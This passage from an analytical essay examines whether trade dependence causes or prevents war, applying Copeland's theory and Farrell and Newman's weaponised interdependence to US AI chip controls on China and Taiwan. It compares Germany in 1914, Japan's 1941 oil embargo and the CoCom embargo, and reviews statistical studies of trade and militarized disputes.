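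Low dependence removes most of the motive for war but also some of the restraint. At 90%, the highly dependent state would give up 11.5 by fighting, while the less dependent state would give up only 7.1. Two countries that trade heavily are therefore safer than two that hardly trade, as long as both are confident the trade will last.

The result depends heavily on the value assigned to war. If war were worth −20, even certainty that trade would be cut off would not justify it, and a nuclear war would surely be worse than that. Like the model of preventive war, this model applies to a war that the attacker expects to keep limited.

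Copeland also uses expectations about future trade to explain why relations sometimes improved when trade was small. From 1971 to 1973, and again in the late 1980s, Soviet leaders became more accommodating towards the United States because they expected much more trade with the West. The first thaw did not last. In 1972 Soviet leaders thought President Nixon could deliver what he promised, but within two years Watergate and a more assertive Congress had destroyed that belief. Promises about trade face the same commitment problem as any other promise between states.

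The political scientist Erik Gartzke doubts that the theory is new. In his view, the older argument about lost trade already covered both a country that trades now and will continue and one that will start trading if it stays at peace, because both have the same thing to lose from war. He seems right about how trade restrains war. But the older argument left out the −15, the damage a cut-off does to an economy that has adapted to trade. Without that damage, no fall in trade expectations could make peace worse than war.

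Copeland offers two reasons a trading partner might cut off trade even when doing so could start a war that hurts both countries. The partner may demand too much in return for continuing to trade, such as concessions that would leave the other country weak, or it may worry about what the other country will do with the wealth it gains. Leaders who fear a war can also make one more likely by reducing trade, because this gives the other side more reason to start one. In The Jacob Shapiro Podcast's *How to Avoid a U.S.-China War*, Copeland similarly argues that people who predict a Chinese invasion of Taiwan help to bring it about.

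An economic treaty could lower the risk of war by raising p, even if it were not fully believable. In the example, raising p from 40% to 50% raises the value of peace from −5 to −2.5, which is already better than war. Copeland grants that institutions such as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, can improve expectations by making it easier to punish cheaters, but doubts that they have mattered much between great powers. One reason was that the Soviet Union and China had been outside them, which no longer holds because China has since joined the WTO. Copeland's other reason, that great powers change each other's expectations mainly through bilateral diplomacy, still describes the United States and China well.

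### How a hub becomes a weapon

Copeland's example has only two countries, whereas an AI chip passes through many. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how one government can gain control over such a network without having built it. Networks tend to develop hubs because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, a service becomes more useful as more people use it, and the firms at the centre learn fastest. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, had about 500 member firms in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. The banks wanted cheaper and safer messages, but the system they created also meant that a government could stop a country's payments.

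A government with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require legal or physical power over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that power. The United States has been able to do both with SWIFT when its European allies agreed. It could collect information through the internet but could not shut other countries out, because it had no institutions for making American internet companies do so. Nobody can easily do either with oil, because it has too many sellers.

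The Foreign Direct Product Rule gives the US government strong legal power over the chip trade. Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, explains in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* that the rule forbids even foreign companies to sell blacklisted Chinese firms anything they make with American tools, software or designs. This gives the United States leverage over factories in Taiwan. But enforcement is much weaker than the law. Pottinger reports that the responsible agency has at times had only two officers in China to check where controlled goods end up.

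Using a chokepoint also gives other countries a reason to get around it. Farrell and Newman expect targets, and states that fear becoming targets, to leave the network, build a substitute or look for hubs of their own. As an example, they cite the Chinese government, which began to rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers after the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from its suppliers.

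China has also looked for hubs of its own. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, China modelled its 2020 Export Control Law heavily on the American system and used its new powers to restrict rare earth exports in response to American tariffs in 2025. Xi Jinping had described the purpose in a 2020 speech that Pottinger quotes. He called for making foreign production chains more dependent on China, as a "countermeasure and deterrent capability" against anyone who might cut off its supplies.

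Supporters of the American controls deny that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* dates the Chinese leadership's worry about chips to more than a decade ago, and Pottinger points to a 2014 plan to meet 70% of China's chip demand from domestic production by 2025. So the ambition came before the controls, although that fits Farrell and Newman's point about states that only fear a cut-off. But the American think tank Defense Priorities cites an official US estimate that Chinese firms made just 5.9% of the chips used in China in 2020, against a target of 40%. Chinese companies could still buy better chips abroad, and most did. The controls stopped them from buying the best ones, which probably increased Chinese chipmakers' sales more than it strengthened the government's determination to become self-sufficient.

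### Taiwanese chips and the motive to attack

*When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022) applied the theory to Taiwan in August 2022, two months before the United States introduced its broad chip controls. China then relied on the island for more than 90% of its high-end chips, and Copeland thought that China's hopes of catching up with the United States depended on this supply. If Chinese officials came to suspect that the United States would cut it off, they might decide to take the island before their economy declined, as Japan chose war after the American oil embargo of 1941. In June 2022, a prominent Chinese economist had said that China should seize TSMC if it faced sanctions like those on Russia.

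Copeland did not think an attack was close. Dependence was still restraining China, as its response to a visit to Taiwan by US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had just shown. China held large military exercises, but its trade sanctions fell mainly on Taiwanese farm products and spared semiconductors. Copeland advised promising China continued access to Taiwanese chips, though not to the Dutch machines for making them, as long as it behaved moderately.

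The United States did nearly the opposite, and more than four years later China has not attacked. This counts against a strong version of the argument, that losing the best chips is enough to cause a war. It counts less against the weaker version, because smuggling, rented computing power and the later H200 approvals kept the cut-off from being complete, so Chinese leaders could reasonably have put the chance of continued access well above zero.

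The comparison to oil also has a problem, because war helps a country that has lost its supplies only if it can capture them. A captured well still produces oil if the new owner can repair the equipment, but Copeland accepts that an attack on Taiwan might destroy the chip factories.

### Does the silicon shield work?

People who believe that chip factories protect Taiwan think that China and the United States both need the factories, so China will not wreck them and the United States will defend them.

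An invader would almost certainly not benefit from seizing TSMC's factories. Defense Priorities called them a "hollow prize" in 2022, because even a sudden shutdown would damage equipment that takes months or years to repair or replace, and many of TSMC's engineers might refuse to work for an occupier. An industry study it cites found at least 50 bottlenecks in the supply chain, most of them in the United States or allied countries. Pham and Scholten's point about foreign inputs leads to the same conclusion. Pottinger adds that TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs, and that those customers would no longer trust it after a seizure.

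Chinese leaders might believe otherwise. Pottinger mentions nationalist commentators who think China could take over the factories and keep them running. But Defense Priorities notes that China still recruits Taiwanese engineers and invests heavily in its own plants, which it would have less reason to do if it planned to capture TSMC.

If Taiwan's chip plants would be worthless to an invader, China has one less reason to invade, but the chips deter it only if it fears losing them. The industry study estimates that a year without Taiwan's contract chipmakers would cost the world's electronics companies $490 billion in revenue. That loss is small compared with the damage from the war itself. Defense Priorities cites a RAND estimate that a year of severe fighting with the United States would shrink China's economy by 25% to 35%. A government willing to accept that damage to take Taiwan would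 hardly be deterred by the loss of chips, and one that could be deterred would wait to invade until it no longer needed them.

This argument is slightly too simple, because losses add up. If China expected the United States to stay out of a blockade, the lost chips would make up a much larger share of China's total losses and might change its decision. The point about waiting is harder to answer. Any protection that comes from China's dependence will weaken as China finds substitutes, and Pham and Scholten are right that American controls encourage it to find them.

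The controls also weaken the shield directly, because an invasion would not cost China access to products it already cannot buy. China would still risk losing the trade that continues, including chips, design software, and parts for the older machines in its factories. Pham and Scholten's larger claim, that China would still give up a great deal, holds only while that trade is substantial.

The second part of the shield depends on American needs, which are also changing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taiwan* (2025) reports that Taiwanese chipmakers have pledged record investments in American factories. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan announced a trade and investment agreement to support chip production in the United States. Messingschlager (2026), in *Trump’s Taiwan Gamble*, argues that treating commitments to Taiwan as deals can speed up arms deliveries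 but makes it less certain that the United States would punish an attack.

Pham and Scholten see little harm in a TSMC factory in Arizona, which would still depend on foreign suppliers, but they object to copying the whole supply chain inside the United States. Their approach protects the international network better than it protects Taiwan, because an American president deciding whether to fight for the island would consider how badly the United States needed its chips, and every chip made in Arizona reduces that need. Defense Priorities accepts this reasoning and welcomes the result. It wants the United States to find other suppliers so that chips never become a reason for war with China.

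New factories may even make the next few years safer, because Chinese leaders have a reason to wait if they expect American interest in Taiwan to fade. Defense Priorities worries more about an American military build-up around the island, which could convince Chinese leaders that their chances of taking it will only get worse. For now the factories' effect is limited, since Taiwan still makes virtually all of the leading AI chips.

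### The case for controls

Pottinger argues, by contrast, that dependence on imported chips can deter China from war over Taiwan, because Xi would have to believe that China could manage the consequences. Export controls tend to delay a rival rather than stop it, but the delay keeps China reliant on imports for longer, so a war would still leave it short of chips. Pottinger therefore wants to restrict the means of making chips more than the chips themselves. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura buy power supplies and other subsystems from American, European and Japanese companies, and would struggle to replace foreign machines without them. Pottinger compares this to stopping China from becoming OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, rather than cutting off its oil.

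This is surprisingly close to what Copeland recommended. Both Copeland and Pottinger would sell China most chips but withhold chipmaking machines, although Copeland fears that China will lose its supply of foreign chips and Pottinger fears that it will stop needing them. Their goals are compatible if China believes that it will keep its access in peacetime and lose it if it attacks.

This compromise fails for advanced AI chips. Pottinger would keep chips out of China's missiles, supercomputers and other advanced military and surveillance systems, but he also argues that the Chinese government can make any company secretly serve the armed forces. If so, American officials cannot safely tell civilian buyers from military ones. He cites Phytium, a Chinese firm involved in military supercomputing, whose chips TSMC made until the United States blacklisted the firm.

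The military case for withholding AI chips is therefore serious. Pham and Scholten accept that such chips support autonomous weapons and command systems, and that denying them to China gains the United States time. They cite estimates that China will not have a working extreme ultraviolet machine before 2030. But they think the United States has wasted much of the advantage by tightening and loosening its rules, for example by lifting restrictions on chip design software in July 2025. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) is more pessimistic about controls in general, arguing that they expand until enforcement weakens and allies defect, and that the current ones already leak. Perry World House argues that selling freely would not keep China dependent on American technology either, because China buys foreign chips while developing its own.

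Controls lower the value of peace for China by making future trade less certain, but also that of war by holding back its armed forces. In Copeland's example, cutting the likelihood of future trade (p) from 90% to 40% lowers the value of peace from 7.5 to −5, so the controls deter an attack only if they also push the value of war below −5. Leaders can lose confidence in their supplies on the day a new rule comes out, but a shortage of AI chips takes years to affect their weapons, and the danger of war is greatest between those two points. Pham and Scholten would give the controls expiry dates and clear conditions for removal, which would leave Chinese leaders some reason to expect trade to return.

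## Historical cases: Germany in 1914, Japan in 1941 and the Cold War embargo

Copeland's theory implies that leaders become more willing to fight when they expect to lose vital supplies. Diaries, war plans and minutes of meetings can show whether any leaders have reasoned this way, but not how often leaders do. Historians often study Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 because both countries went to war, and far fewer people study embargoes that were not followed by war. The Western technology embargo on the Soviet bloc, known as CoCom after the committee that ran it, is a useful comparison because it lasted more than four decades without a war between the two sides.

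### Germany's fear of Russia in 1914

Before the First World War, the industrial powers relied heavily on imports. Raw materials and food made up more than 80% of the main imports of Britain, Germany, France and the United States in 1911–13, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Raw Materials* (2015). Future enemies were also close trading partners. Germany supplied nearly half of Russia's imports in 1913.

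German leaders feared Russia's growth. Russia was enlarging its army and using French loans to build railways towards the German border, a programme it expected to complete in 1917. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary that Germany should fight before Russia finished rearming. In July the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, privately described Russia's growth as a nightmare that weighed more heavily on Germany every year. This is close to a pure commitment problem, since Russia could not have reassured German leaders with any promise about its conduct after 1917.

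Trade's role is less clear. Copeland argues that German leaders also expected other powers to shut them out of markets and raw materials through higher tariffs and closed empires. The historian William Mulligan likewise treats trade and finance before 1914 as both a source of tension and a reason for peace, according to *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*, a review of his book in Engelsberg Ideas.

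Gartzke and Lupu (2011), in *Economic Interdependence and the First World War*, defend the view that trade makes war less likely. They point out that the powers that traded most with one another had settled their crises largely without bloodshed in the decades before the war. The war began in Eastern Europe, where trade links were weaker and crises regularly turned violent. In the published version, *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), they add that the trading powers were drawn in by alliances, which had left decisions about war to partners with less to lose from it.

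This explanation fits Austria-Hungary and Serbia well, but it fits Germany less well, since Germany traded heavily with Russia and still chose to back Austria-Hungary. Moltke's argument also gave Germany its own reason to fight. Trade may have restrained German leaders less than it should have because some expected a short war that would interrupt it only briefly. 1914-1918-Online concludes, with qualifications, that the expectation of a short war shaped the powers' economic planning.

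Overall, 1914 is better evidence for preventive war than for Copeland's theory. The best-known German statements from that spring and summer are much more about Russian soldiers and railways than about markets.

### How Japan lost its oil

The link between trade and war is much easier to document for Japan. Japanese army officers had studied Germany's defeat in 1918 and concluded that Germany had the best army in the world but relied on imports the British navy could stop. The historian Michael Barnhart explains in ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today* that Japan was even more vulnerable. It imported 90% of its petroleum, mostly from the United States. The army decided that Japan had to become self-sufficient by conquering territory with the resources it lacked.

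Sanctions strengthened this belief. In ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, the historian Nick Mulder says that Germany and Japan both focused more on their own weaknesses after the League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy in 1935. But Japan's attempt to become self-sufficient at first made it more dependent on the United States, because its war in China used up fuel and metal that it had to buy from there.

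The American restrictions built up over two years. The dates below come mainly from *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) and the chapter *Japan's Search for Oil*.

| Date | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1937 | Invades China | |
| July 1939 to January 1940 | | Gives notice to end its 1911 trade treaty with Japan, then lets it lapse |
| July 1940 | | Begins licensing exports; bans sales of high-octane aviation fuel and some steel and scrap iron |
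| September 1940 | Enters northern Indochina; allies with Germany and Italy | Bans all scrap iron |
| December 1940 to January 1941 | | Adds iron ore, steel, copper, zinc, nickel and other materials |
| February to March 1941 | | Restricts drilling and refining equipment and storage tanks |
| July 1941 | Decides to advance south; occupies southern Indochina | Freezes Japanese assets |

Japan got around some of these measures. When it could no longer buy the best aviation fuel, it bought more crude oil, which was still unrestricted, and refined it to a higher grade at home. In the first half of 1941 it also obtained American licences for 7 million barrels of gasoline and nearly 16 million barrels of crude. According to a US State Department record, the United States kept allowing oil exports to Japan after war broke out in Europe because American commanders were not ready to fight in the Atlantic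 and the Pacific at once, and officials wanted time to prepare.

The freeze of 26 July 1941 ended these sales, although President Roosevelt had not intended it to. Under the new rules, a Japanese buyer needed an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to release the dollars. According to Record, Roosevelt wanted to keep some oil going to Japan and tighten the "noose" now and then. His order of 1 August banned exports of motor and aviation fuel but allowed other petroleum products in pre-war quantities, as United Press Association's *Embargo on Oil* reported at the time.

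Officials who favoured a harder line, led by Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau at the Treasury, then refused every application. Roosevelt discovered this after returning from a meeting with Winston Churchill in August and let it stand, for reasons that remain unclear. As late as 28 August he told the Japanese ambassador that Japan might still receive significant amounts of oil.

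Britain and the Netherlands joined the freeze, which cut Japan off from its nearest alternative source of oil, the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia). Record estimates that Japan lost between 50% and 75% of its foreign trade in total.

### The oil gauge and the decision for war

*Japan's Search for Oil* puts the country's stocks at 70 million barrels at the beginning of 1941 and about 50 million in September. At a reduced rate of 75,000 barrels a day, the September stocks would last about 22 months, and a war would use them up faster. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of fighting. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the planning board, warned in September that stocks would run out by June or July 1942. The estimates differed by about a year, but all of them implied that Japan would soon be unable to fight.

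Early in 1941 a War Ministry study had compared going to war with staying at peace, the same comparison that leaders make in Copeland's model. It found that if Japan went to war that spring, it would face acute fuel shortages by the third year. If Japan stayed at peace and the United States and Britain cut off all trade, the lack of fuel would be fatal. The study concluded that war was the better choice, though a war of more than two years would bring extreme hardship.

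Japan also faced a military deadline. It had 70% as much naval tonnage as the United States in late 1941, and its planners correctly expected this to fall to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Japanese leaders therefore faced both pressures described in the earlier theories, because they expected to lose their supplies and to see their rival become much stronger.

Japan could meet its oil import needs by conquering the Dutch East Indies, even though they produced only about 3% of the world's oil. *The Fatal Turn*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, describes a plan to capture the islands within 150 days. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the Philippines to stop American forces from interfering. It expected to seize and fortify the territory it needed, then negotiate with the United States rather than defeat it outright.

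The two governments kept talking until late November. The hardest issue was the American demand that Japan withdraw its troops from China, which the army minister, Hideki Tojo, refused. Prince Konoye, the prime minister, failed to change Tojo's mind, and Tojo replaced him in October. *The Decision for War*, the next chapter of the same history, describes a three-month truce that American officials drafted, under which Japan would leave southern Indochina and receive some cotton, medical supplies and oil for civilian use. China protested sharply, with Churchill's support, and Roosevelt and his secretary of state, Cordell Hull, dropped the idea on 26 November. They thought Japan was unlikely to accept and did not want to weaken Chinese morale.

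Three days later Konoye asked whether Japan could carry on without trade and without war. Tojo replied that this would mean "gradual impoverishment". On 1 December the government decided to go to war.

### Did the embargo cause the war?

Butow (1996), in *How Roosevelt Attacked Japan at Pearl Harbor*, rejects the idea that Roosevelt pushed Japan into war. He describes the freeze as a long-delayed response to repeated Japanese aggression, which restraint had only encouraged. The Japanese high command wanted Southeast Asia's resources for its own reasons, including that Germany might otherwise get them. Butow also denies that Hull's final note of 26 November was an ultimatum. It set no deadline, and the commander of the Japanese fleet had issued orders for Pearl Harbor three weeks earlier.

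The dates support much of this. By July 1941, Japan had been fighting in China for four years. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, its leaders decided to expand southwards even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The embargo therefore cannot explain why Japan wanted an empire or why it was heading for conflict with the United States.

The embargo helps to explain why war came in 1941. *The Fatal Turn* reports that the strength of the American reaction surprised the Japanese government, which at first drew back. The army and navy did not agree on a plan for war against all their opponents in the region until the weeks after the asset freeze. Record calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the war but concludes that the embargo provoked Japan instead of deterring it.

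The terms for lifting the embargo mattered as much as the embargo. The United States would restore trade if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina, but Japan's leaders regarded withdrawal as giving up their country's status as a great power. They also feared that the United States would use the same leverage again to demand more. A country in that position has little reason to expect good trade in future, whatever the other side offers.

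American officials should have seen the danger, and some did. Roosevelt said in 1940 that cutting off oil would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies, and navy analysts made a similar prediction in 1941. But Barnhart told ChinaTalk that most of the State Department thought Japan would never risk a war that would ruin its economy. Acheson still argued after the war that no rational Japanese leader could have expected anything but disaster. He was right that war would be disastrous, but Japan's leaders also expected disaster if they didn't fight.

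### The technology embargo on the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, formed in 1949 and lasted until 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They met in Paris to agree on lists of technology with military uses that they would not sell to communist countries. The lists included computers, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. CoCom was never established by treaty because several governments did not want to publicize their discrimination against Soviet trade.

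In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno think the Cold War embargo plausibly slowed the Soviet armed forces but find it hard to say by how much. In 1978 the Pentagon official in charge of the controls said they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

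By the early 1980s about a thousand Soviet intelligence officers were working to steal technology. Western governments also allowed many restricted exports. CoCom members could ask for exceptions, and in the 1970s they did so thousands of times a year. In the best-known violation, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba and a Norwegian state-owned firm sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar machines. American investigators uncovered the sale in 1987, a year after Japan signed a chip trade agreement under American pressure.

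The allies' worst quarrel was over a gas pipeline. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies helping to build the pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, normally a close ally, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to ignore the American rules and honour their contracts.

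Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* describes how the United States imposed a total embargo on China in December 1950, while American and Chinese troops were fighting in Korea. Its allies followed with controls tighter than those on the Soviet Union. They lost interest once the fighting stopped in 1953 and had dropped the tighter controls by 1957, but the United States kept its embargo into the early 1970s. British trade with China grew from $73.5 million in 1950 to $1.1 billion in 1970.

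### Why four decades of denial did not lead to war

The Soviet Union had its own oil and metals, so CoCom could not bring its economy to a halt within two years. CoCom withheld machines and know-how, which mattered more for the next decade's weapons than for those already in service. The Soviet Union could also steal or smuggle much of what it wanted. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union's main difficulty was using the technology it obtained. Factory managers had quotas to meet and lost out if they stopped to install something new. Capturing Western factories would not have solved that problem. Both sides also had nuclear weapons from 1949.

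All these explanations fit the same outcome, so the Soviet case alone cannot show which mattered most. China's experience in the 1950s helps a little, because China had no nuclear weapons until 1964. Between 1950 and 1954 the non-communist world's share of its trade fell from 71% to 26%, yet China did not go to war to get its supplies back. It had another supplier, the Soviet Union, which accounted for more than half of its trade in 1952. This suggests that a substitute supplier can remove much of the motive for war even when an embargo is severe, though China's Soviet ally did have nuclear weapons.

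The absence of war while CoCom's export controls were in force does not show that the controls kept the peace. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Berlin and Cuba for reasons that had little to do with the embargo.

### What Lind and Mastanduno expect this time

In one respect the United States is as well placed now as it was then, since it and its closest partners again control the most important technology. Lind and Mastanduno think that nearly everything else is harder:

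- The Soviet Union threatened most CoCom members directly. The Netherlands and Germany face no such threat from China, and South Korea and Taiwan fear being drawn into a US–China war.
- Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than 10% of CoCom members' total trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.
- CoCom decisions applied to all members at once. Today the United States negotiates with each government separately, and Chinese companies have stockpiled equipment between the American announcement and the allied one.

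Chinese companies are also much better at using foreign technology than Soviet factories were. Lind and Mastanduno nevertheless advise against a new CoCom, because a formal organisation would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides, and some might not join. They recommend keeping the controls narrow and not punishing allies.

Their evidence ends in August 2025, and they may underrate what the controls have achieved. They treat the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that the controls have failed, but good models do not prove that China has enough chips, and the gap in compute remains very large. They are more convincing about the allies, who have more reason to defect as the list of controls grows.

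### How the cases compare with the chip controls

| | Germany, 1914 | Japan, 1941 | Soviet bloc, 1949–1994 | China and AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it lost | Little; feared losing markets | 50–75% of foreign trade, including nearly all imported oil | Technology with military uses | The best AI chips, HBM and the machines to make them |
| Time before shortage | None expected soon, but Russia would finish rearming in 1917 | Roughly 10 to 24 months | No fixed date | No fixed date |
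| Substitutes | Other markets | Very few | Domestic industry, theft, smuggling | Domestic chips, smuggling, rented compute, some licensed imports |
| Would conquest help? | It could stop Russia's rise | Yes, by capturing oilfields | Probably not | Not with the shortage |
| Nuclear weapons | Neither side | Neither side | Both sides | Both sides |

Mulder told ChinaTalk that the American, British and Dutch governments, which cut off Japan's oil in 1941, now restrict China's access to chip technology, and that Japan has joined them. He does not claim that the situations are the same, and China's loss is far smaller than Japan's was. Lind and Mastanduno report that Chinese firms ordered over $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023–24. China imports more than $2.5 trillion of goods a year, so even orders three times as large would be less than 1% of one year's imports. A small import can still be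 vital, as oil was for Japan, whose ships could not sail without it. Most of China's economy, however, runs without advanced AI chips. The CoCom embargo is therefore the better comparison on this point, at least until much more of China's economy depends on AI.

A chip embargo also creates a different time pressure from an oil embargo. A navy burns its oil, but chips keep working for years, so a country that can't buy more still has the compute it started with, though its position weakens relative to a rival that keeps buying. Germany in 1914 is the closest match, because its deadline came from Russia's progress rather than from dwindling supplies. If Chinese leaders became convinced that the United States would reach AGI by a particular year, that year could worry them as 1917 worried Moltke. Mazarr's reading of Chinese official thinking suggests that they have no such date in mind.

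China has better substitutes than either Japan or the Soviet Union had. Japan hoped to make fuel from coal but could not produce nearly enough. Chinese developers can link larger numbers of weaker chips, which is expensive and wastes electricity but is a much milder problem than having no fuel. One expert whom Lind and Mastanduno quote estimated that a Chinese company might need at least 3,000 of Nvidia's reduced H800 chips to match 1,000 unrestricted H100s.

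The analogy with Japan is weakest on conquest, because TSMC's factories, unlike oilfields, would be of little use to whoever captured them. But destroying or blockading them would cut off the United States, which now gets most of the compute they produce, even though China would get no more chips itself. A Chinese government that cared mainly about its relative position in AI might see some value in that. Japan gained nothing comparable from burning oilfields, so the 1941 case is no guide to how strong this motive would be.

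Nuclear weapons make the Cold War the best guide to whether the United States or China would deliberately start an all-out war. They are less certain to prevent a limited war over Taiwan, and Japan's leaders also thought in 1941 that they could fight for limited aims.

None of the three earlier targets could retaliate economically as China can. The Soviet Union was a minor trading partner, and Japan's main export to the United States was silk. China can withhold minerals that American companies need, so it can respond to a cut-off without using force. It can also offer those minerals in negotiations, as in the 2025 bargain over chips and minerals. In 1941 the United States demanded that Japan withdraw troops, and Japan had no comparable commodity to offer instead.

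## Statistical studies of trade, trade agreements and armed conflict

Statistical studies can estimate whether trade changes the odds of armed conflict because, unlike histories of a few famous wars, they also count the years in which countries traded and stayed at peace. Most researchers compare pairs of countries, since world totals are not much help. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) point out in *Make Trade Not War?* that trade grew in the late nineteenth century while wars continued, then trade and conflict fell together between the world wars. Ito (2025) reports in *Trade and War, Revisited* that countries have become much more dependent on each other since 1945 without any fall in the number of military disputes.

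### How the studies work

Each observation in these studies is one pair of countries in one year, such as France and Germany in 1970. Researchers record how much the two countries traded, how far apart they are, other factors that might affect conflict, and whether they had a militarized dispute that year. The dispute records usually come from the Correlates of War project, an academic database in which disputes are graded from 1 to 5. Level 3 is a display of force, such as a mobilisation or a ship movement. Level 4 is a use of force, such as a blockade, and level 5 is a war that kills at least 1,000 military personnel. There have been fewer than 100 wars between states since 1815, which is too few for reliable estimates, so researchers commonly count all disputes at level 3 or above.

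What counts as a dispute makes a large difference to what the results mean. The main sample in Martin and colleagues has 223,788 observations from 1950 to 2000. Disputes occurred in 1,223 of them (0.55%), and only 134 of those were wars. China's 2025 exercise around Taiwan would probably count as a dispute, but a factor that makes exercises rarer does not necessarily make invasions rarer.

One of their simpler regressions covers 4,558 observations of pairs of neighbouring countries less than 1,000 km apart. It relates the odds of a dispute to two kinds of trade, both measured four years earlier as a share of the countries' economies. It controls for the distance between them and the years since their last dispute.

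| | Coefficient | Effect of doubling this trade on the odds of a dispute | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with each other | −0.127 | 8% lower | 2% to 14% lower |
| Trade with all other countries | 0.275 | 21% higher | 2% to 43% higher |

The trade figures are in logarithms, so doubling trade multiplies the odds of a dispute by 2 raised to the power of the coefficient. For two countries' trade with each other, that is 2^−0.127, or 0.92. If two neighbours start with a 5% risk of a dispute each year, doubling their trade with each other lowers it to about 4.6%, while doubling their trade with everyone else instead raises it to about 6%.

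Martin and colleagues explain the second, less intuitive result with a bargaining model close to Fearon's, in which talks are more likely to fail when the two sides would lose less from war. A country with many trading partners loses less by fighting any one of them.

### Why other studies reached different answers

Oneal and Russett (1999) found that trade significantly reduces conflict once proximity is taken into account. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) cautions that their results are correlations and do not prove that trade was the cause. It also reports that in Barbieri's (1996) study of European data from 1870 to 1938, low to moderate interdependence could go with fewer conflicts and high interdependence with more.

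Part of the disagreement may come from geography. Neighbours trade and fight more than distant countries do, so a study that ignores distance can make trade appear to increase conflict. Martin and colleagues note that Barbieri did not control for distance. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because the period Barbieri studied includes the years before 1914, when future enemies traded heavily.

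Gartzke argued in 2007 that open capital markets matter more for peace than trade does. Investors can move their money as soon as a leader makes a threat, so a leader who accepts that loss gives the other side some evidence that the threat is not a bluff. This would help with Fearon's problem of private information, which trade on its own does little to solve. China still restricts cross-border capital flows, so the mechanism is probably weaker between China and the United States than among countries with open capital markets.

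Researchers also disagree about how trade with the rest of the world affects the risk of conflict between two countries. A review by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, cites research that found global openness to trade made conflict less likely, perhaps because other countries prefer peaceful trading partners and a war between two countries can disrupt their trade with everyone else. Martin and colleagues found that after a dispute, a country's exports to third countries did not change measurably and its imports from them fell by about 5% at most. This supports their side of the argument for the disputes they studied, but most of those were small. A war between the United States and China around Taiwan would surely disrupt trade far beyond the two countries.

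### Does trade prevent conflict, or conflict prevent trade?

A regression that matches trade and war in the same year could make an effect of war look like a cause. For the Korean War, it would record very little trade between the United States and China alongside a war, even though the war had caused the American embargo that reduced the trade.

Martin and colleagues estimate that trade between two countries is 22% to 38% below its expected level in the year of a dispute and takes about 17 years to recover fully. Using trade figures from four years earlier therefore only partly removes the effect of disputes on trade, so their main regression also controls for any dispute the pair had in the previous 20 years.

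Friendship is harder to account for, because friendly countries may trade more and fight less without either causing the other. Comparing each pair of countries only with itself in other years is one way to remove such lasting differences. When Martin and colleagues did this, the effect of trade between the two countries disappeared, while the effect of openness to all other countries remained. They attribute the disappearance to unreliable data on trade between countries in conflict. They may be right, but the effect would also disappear if friendship had produced the original correlation.

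To test cause and effect, Martin and colleagues looked for changes in trade that had nothing to do with relations between the two countries. One source was the tariff preferences that the European Economic Community began giving poor countries in 1971. These helped a poor country sell to Europe regardless of how it got on with its neighbour, so if disputes with the neighbour then became more frequent, trade was a more likely cause. Martin and colleagues report that the two kinds of trade still had opposite effects. However, they had to leave out every country that had granted such preferences, including the United States, so their best test of cause and effect contains no US–China observations.

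### From neighbours to great powers

Martin and colleagues recalculated the estimated risk of a dispute in 2000 with trade at its 1970 level to see how much globalisation had mattered. The figures below are averages for countries less than 1,000 km apart.

| Trade levels | Yearly risk of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of trade as in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other as in 1970 | 4.81% |
| Trade with everyone else as in 1970 | 3.41% |
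| Both kinds as in 1970 | 3.67% |

The growth of trade thus raised the risk by about a fifth overall. But the effects were extremely small for countries more than 2,000 km apart, and Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 km apart. Martin and colleagues reason that trade affects whether a dispute escalates, and that distant countries seldom have disputes.

That description fits the United States and China poorly, because they have a serious dispute over Taiwan despite the distance between them. Great powers may be different, since pairs that included a permanent member of the UN Security Council had 37% higher odds of a dispute than otherwise similar pairs. But the study does not estimate whether trade restrains those powers from disputes with distant countries, as it seems to restrain neighbours, so applying the neighbours' figures to them is a guess.

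If the figures did apply, current policy would be worrying. When the United States and China look for new suppliers of minerals and chips, they buy less from each other and more from other countries, and both changes would raise the risk of conflict.
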